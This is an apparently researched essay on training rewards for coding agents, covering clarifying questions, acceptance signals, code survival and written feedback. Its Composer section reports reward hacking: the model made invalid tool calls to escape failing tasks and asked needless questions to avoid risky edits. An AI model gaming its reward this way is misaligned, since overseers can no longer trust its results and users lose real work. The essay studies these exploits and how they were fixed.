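GPT-5.2 gained the most but also asked too often. Earlier trials had shown that agents could reliably work out the missing information in 35 of the 100 tasks. GPT-5.2 must have asked in at least 46% of its attempts at those 35 tasks, even if it asked in every attempt at the other 65.

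The model asked about 2.9 questions over three attempts, so each question raised the success rate by about 7.7 points. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, the penalties would have outweighed that gain. This comparison is rough because a developer would normally run only one attempt, where the benefit may differ.

Prompting can change how often a model asks, without any training. On a separate set of tool-use tasks, Pu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions over 300 attempts when told the user was busy, and 266 when told the user was waiting to answer. The gain in its progress score rose from 16.7 to 25.6 points, so the first 124 questions added an average of about 0.13 points each and the extra 142 about 0.06.

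The newest of these benchmarks, *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers more recent models. Huang and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, with four kinds of agent software on 48 tasks. Each task had a complete version and six versions with something ambiguous or missing. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so to estimate what an answer would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task.

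| What is unclear | Runs with a question | Success | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 76.5% | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint, missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

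Even with perfect replies, the agents' success rate would stay below 37% in every incomplete version, mainly because they seldom ask. They ask most when the goal is clearly missing. They asked in only 13.2% of runs when the goal was ambiguous and the request looked complete, which is closer to the export button example.

The last row is the most worrying. When the task did not mention a restriction, such as a ban on reading certain data, agents finished 77.5% of runs and broke the restriction in all of them. Nothing prompts an agent to ask when it sees no obstacle. But using this test as a training reward could be as unfair as using a hidden test that nobody could infer.

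The agent software also made a large difference. One of the four packages, NullClaw, led to questions in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the others. A team may therefore get more questions by changing the software around the model.

### Would this work with real developers?

In both training experiments, a language model simulated the user and had the complete request or the intended meaning. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 question a client before building software from scratch, also uses a language model as the client. Real developers may misunderstand a question, reply hours later or say "whatever you think". Such responses lower a or raise c in the decision rule, so experiments with simulated users probably overstate how much asking helps.

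Deleting text also creates ambiguity that is unusually easy to resolve, because restoring the deleted sentence settles it. Pu and colleagues explicitly leave out requests with several valid readings, which is the problem in the export button example. Li, Wu and Chang did check how natural their requests seemed. Two experts rated 50 of them 4.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.25 for real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. This suggests that the wording is realistic, but not that developers leave the same gaps.

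Some gaps in a request exist because the developer hasn't made a decision yet. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a study in which 14 students and professional engineers worked with two coding assistants. One task was to control which users of a conference management system could see information about which papers. Even a longer request could not include those rules until someone had chosen them.

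Developers who can't say what they want in advance may recognise the right result when they see it. Suppose the agent builds "all rows" first, and having to correct a wrong guess reduces the value by 0.2. With p = 0.7, building first is worth 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94, slightly more than the 0.9 for asking. But if the developer notices only half of the wrong guesses, the value falls to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.82, and asking is better again. Relying on feedback after delivery instead of asking is therefore safer for a button's colour than for rows missing from a file, which are harder to notice.

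The timing of questions also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning when to ask assume that information is equally useful at any point in a task. An agent that asks immediately may waste the developer's time on something it could have found in the repository, while one that waits too long may have to rewrite its code. CLARITI asks all its questions before the coding agent starts, so it cannot learn to balance these risks.

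Data from ordinary use are scarce. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. This finding doesn't show whether the questions were useful or whether the agent missed more important ones.

Other studies collect the kinds of data a better reward would need. *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (2025) logged prompts from 16 students and professional developers, and nobody had shortened these prompts on purpose. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed professional developers for five days as their editor offered unprompted suggestions. A similar study of questions could measure c directly by recording how long developers take to answer each question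 and how long they then need to return to their work.

Rewarding a model for passing the final tests, with a penalty for each question, may be more practical for a coding agent than it was for CLARITI. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't use the final test result as a reward because every set of questions would have required a full agent run. A team that already trains its coding agent on complete attempts does those runs anyway. It would only have to add a simulated developer with a hidden preference, tests for that preference and the penalty for questions. Real developers could then try the agent on their own requests before and after training, to check whether it interrupts them fewer times per mistake avoided.

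## What do developers' edits, reviews and later changes add to the reward?

Developers answer questions only when an agent asks, but they react to all the code they receive. They accept or reject it, edit it, comment on it in review, and sometimes repair it months later. These reactions can reveal wishes that nobody wrote down, which real developers often have and simulated ones don't.

| Reaction | Typical delay | Can it expose B's copied logic? | Can it expose C's missing rows? |
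|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Seconds | Rarely, because B works | Only if the developer spots the problem at once |
| Editing the code or complaining | Minutes to days | Yes, if the developer replaces the copy with a call to the helper | Yes, once the developer opens the exported file |
| Commenting in a review | Hours to days | Yes, if the reviewer knows the helper | Yes, if the reviewer knows which rows the developer wants |
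| Repairing or reverting the code later | Weeks to months | Yes, if a later change misses the copy | Yes, if somebody needs the missing rows |

### Accepting or rejecting a suggestion

Cursor's Tab model predicts a developer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the developer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains the model on these decisions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

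0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

Each training step needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release every new version before it can take the next step. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

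Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and developers worked as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01 times as many). The model had mainly learned to hold back suggestions that developers would have rejected. This is sensible when intent is unclear, because sometimes nothing in the code shows what the developer will do next.

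Acceptance is much less informative about architecture. Suppose developers accept an export function whenever it exports the rows they want. If 70% of them want every row, A and B both receive an average reward of 0.45.

GitHub first optimised Copilot for acceptance too. *The road to better completions* reports that a heavy focus on the acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also optimises for the number of characters that developers accept and keep. It reports a 20% increase in these characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate, though both figures again come from the vendor.

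Counting the characters developers keep could make B look better than A. A's call `write_table(report.rows, path)` has 30 characters, while B's 25 copied lines might have 750, so B would score 25 times as high if developers kept both. GitHub found that an early version of its model, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote overly long completions with too many comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary comments.

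Acceptance is also a weaker signal if nobody reads the code. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor*, the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month.

### Training Composer on live use

Composer is Cursor's model for longer tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions, and releases it.

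Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. It reports these changes:

| Measure | Change reported by Cursor |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor gives no starting values, sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much these changes matter. But they were measured in real work, which is rare in experiments on rewards for code.

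Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways Composer exploited the reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples where Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of success then earns −0.2 on average, so asking earns more even when the request is clear but the task is hard. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. Scoring the finished code after the user's reply, with a small penalty for each question,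 would reduce the incentive to ask questions to avoid risky edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to exploit the reward in live use, because real users are trying to get things done. This is convincing for faults that users notice, such as broken tool calls. But a user who never notices duplicated code will leave it in the codebase, and it will count as a success in the reward.

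### What an edit reveals

If a developer changes `report.visible_rows` to `report.rows`, the edit shows both the fault and the intended behaviour. It also provides a preference pair with a real request, whereas a language model invented the requests for Themis.

Counting how much code survives is simpler but harder to interpret. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that users committed 59.4% of the code that agents produced. In "vibe coding" sessions, where users leave the coding to the agent, they committed 65.0% of the lines. According to the study, the higher figure could reflect either better code or less scrutiny. Developers may also delete good code because they changed their minds.

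Cursor also uses code survival to evaluate the software around its models. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's changes that remain after fixed periods. Cursor also uses a language model to check users' replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message.

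Direct ratings are clearer than either measure, but few users give them. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) trains a model to predict users' satisfaction from their sessions, then combines its predictions with the ratings. This made confidence intervals nearly 40% narrower on average than those of a standard comparison between two groups of users. Reaching the same precision with ratings alone would take about 2.8 times as many ratings (1 ÷ 0.6²). The method is used to evaluate changes to an agent, but a satisfaction model like this could also supply a reward. It would then carry the same risk of over-optimisation as other learned scores.

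### Learning from written feedback

A rejection lowers the reward without identifying the mistake, whereas a reviewer can explain in a written comment what is wrong and how to fix it. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) trained a code model on such comments, using short Python exercises that the original model had failed.

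In a study by Chen and colleagues, paid annotators commented on one incorrect program for each exercise. In one example, the task was to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list, but the program added up the three lowest numbers of any kind. The annotator pointed out that it had to ignore negative numbers and zero. The researchers trained a second model to use these comments to repair programs, kept the repairs that passed the tests, and then trained the original model on 78 repaired programs.

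| Training data | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% |
| Repairs by the second model, from people's comments | 36% |
| Comments and repairs by InstructGPT, best version | 25% |

People's comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average, compared with 1.1 for comments by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Some of InstructGPT's comments only praised the incorrect code. Chen and colleagues expected this gap to narrow as models improved. A harder problem was that repairs succeeded less often when a comment covered several bugs.

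Annotators took 27 minutes and earned $23 for each comment and repair, so human feedback was expensive even for small exercises. The design would also miss B and C, because annotators saw only programs that had failed their tests. To give feedback on architecture, reviewers would have to comment on code that passes its tests, and something other than those tests would have to check the repairs.

### Turning a comment into a reward for each token

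Newer methods use feedback without training a separate repair model. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the policy first writes an answer and receives feedback, such as an error message. The same model then reads the request and the feedback, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer. The advantage is calculated separately for each possible token:

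advantage of a token = ln(probability with the feedback ÷ probability without it)

Suppose the policy writes C, and the developer replies, "The file should include every row." After `write_table(report.`, the probabilities might change like this:

| Next word | Without the feedback | With the feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `visible_rows` | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 |
| `rows` | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.10 |

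The probability of the call to write_table would hardly change, so training would leave that good choice alone. A single reward for the whole program cannot do this. (In practice, a word like `visible_rows` may span several tokens.)

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The model reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for a strong version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The model appears to have trained on the same problems used for the final score, with only half of the tests visible during training. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, but it does not show how well either model would do on new problems.

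They also tested which information helped. After 60 steps, the policy reached 39.9% with only error messages and other test output, 42.6% with only a correct solution from its own attempts, and 48.3% with both.

The method relies on the model's ability to analyze its own mistakes. It helped the larger Qwen3 models much more than the smaller ones, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did worse with it than with GRPO. The policy being trained also acts as its own teacher, so Hübotter and colleagues had to limit how quickly the teacher changed. Without that limit, training eventually broke down.

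*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found no benefit from feedback when it used the same kind of training on KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors. The model scored 26.3% with detailed feedback on compilation, correctness and speed, and 30.4% without it. The score was higher without the detailed feedback in all three runs, although the reported uncertainty of 8.6 points is larger than the gap.

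A related method in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the policy write a second answer after reading a critique. Training then makes the policy more likely to write the improved version on its first attempt. This can teach the policy a completely different design, whereas rescoring the original answer mostly corrects it word by word.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the use closest to architecture. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, so one mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint where the agent went wrong, then trains the model to act without the hint more as it would have with it. This update applies only to that turn, and Cursor still uses the usual reward for the whole task.

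Cursor used this for coding style and other behaviour, but does not report how much the hints contributed. For B, the hint might be "write_table already does this", inserted just before the agent starts writing its copy. A person or program would still have to detect the duplication first.

Comments about B and C should also be treated differently. "Look for an existing helper before writing a new one" is good advice in most projects, but "Include every row" applies only to this developer, so it belongs in the project's guidance file and not in the model's training.

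### Can a model learn to write useful review comments?

Human reviewers cannot comment on every answer in a training run, so a model would have to write most of the comments. Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, trained a model called CoRAL to write review comments. Their data came from 176,616 review rounds on GitHub, each containing the submitted code, a reviewer's comment and the revised code.

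CoRAL first learned to imitate the human comments. Ben Sghaier and colleagues then trained it further with three different rewards. One measured how similar in meaning a generated comment was to the human one. For the other two, a second model used the comment to revise the code, and the reward depended on how well the revised code matched the developer's revision. The table gives the median BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how much of a generated comment's wording matches the human comment.

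| Reward after imitation | Median BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 7.05 |
| Similar meaning to the human comment | 7.68 |
| How well the second model predicts the developer's revision (loss) | 7.31 |
| Similarity between the second model's revision and the developer's | 8.67 |

OpenAI's o3-mini also compared 1,000 pairs of comments. It preferred the best version of CoRAL in 70% of pairs and the imitation-only model in 25%. In a separate check of 100 pairs, a human judge agreed with o3-mini on 76%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

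Similarity to a human comment is weak evidence that a comment is useful. "Move the declaration outside the loop" and "initialise the variable before the for block" describe the same change but share few words. Comparing meanings solves that problem, but the human comment still covers only what one reviewer chose to mention. If the reviewer of B asked for a clearer variable name and overlooked the copied logic, a comment about the duplication would score badly whether the comparison used wording or meaning.

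Checking what happens after someone follows the comment is better, but this reward can still penalise a better design, as other similarity rewards do. The similarity score was already 0.77 before reinforcement learning, probably because revisions leave most of the code unchanged. A more direct experiment would be to have an agent apply each comment, then check whether the tests still pass and the duplication has gone. Developers could also say which comments they would act on.

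### Waiting for the cost of bad architecture

Cursor receives most feedback on Composer within an hour, but bad architecture may cause no trouble for months. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) raises the same concern about acceptance rates, which don't show whether problems build up as a team keeps using an agent.

Later changes could supply the missing information, but their meaning depends heavily on how researchers measure them. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and compared the results of 88 analyses. When the analyses treated every line as independent, people or agents modified Devin's code sooner than human-written code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But lines in one project often change together, and after allowing for this, only 3 of the 22 comparisons showed a difference, the same number as with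 randomly shuffled labels. Code from agents that people supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human-written code.

A reward also has to distinguish repairs from ordinary improvements. The same study found that keyword rules for classifying changes agreed poorly with human labels (kappa 0.38). Language models agreed with the labels much more closely (0.69 to 0.72), about as closely as two people agree with each other. But correctly identifying a repair does not show which earlier decision made it necessary.

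Suppose the policy writes B in January, and the following happens:

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The policy copies write_table's logic into export_rows |
| March | A developer adds tests for write_table, but none for the copy |
| May | Another agent changes the column separator in write_table and misses the copy |
| June | A customer's accounting program cannot read the exported report, and a developer repairs export_rows |

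The failure needed the copy, the missing test and the incomplete change. Preventing any one of them would have prevented it. Three reasonable rules give the January answer three different penalties:

| Rule for assigning a total penalty of 1 | Penalty for the January answer |
|---|---|
| Blame whoever wrote the repaired lines | 1 |
| Blame the most recent change that led to the failure | 0 |
| Divide the blame equally among the three causes (their Shapley values) | ⅓ |

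The same copy would have received no penalty if nobody had changed the separator. A reward based on how long code survives could even favor the copy, because the copied lines stayed unchanged from January to June. They would count as short-lived only if a developer remembered to update them.

The delay also causes a problem for training. With a new version every five hours, the January policy would be about 720 versions old after 150 days. The current policy may no longer make the same mistakes, and updating it on old answers is less reliable.

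Large amounts of data could still reveal a pattern. Suppose 6% of copies cause a failure within six months, compared with 2% of calls to an existing helper. With about 190 examples of each, the difference would be twice its standard error, if the examples were independent and otherwise similar. But 94% of the copies would cause no failure in that time, so penalising only the failures would leave those copies unpenalised.

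A training team could instead use the later failures to train a reward model that predicts later problems with new code, so that the code can be scored immediately. The training data would need comparisons within the same project, because busy files get more changes and repairs whatever their design. Experiments like CodeThread, which give an agent the same later task from two starting points, could then test whether the patterns the reward model has learned cause failures.
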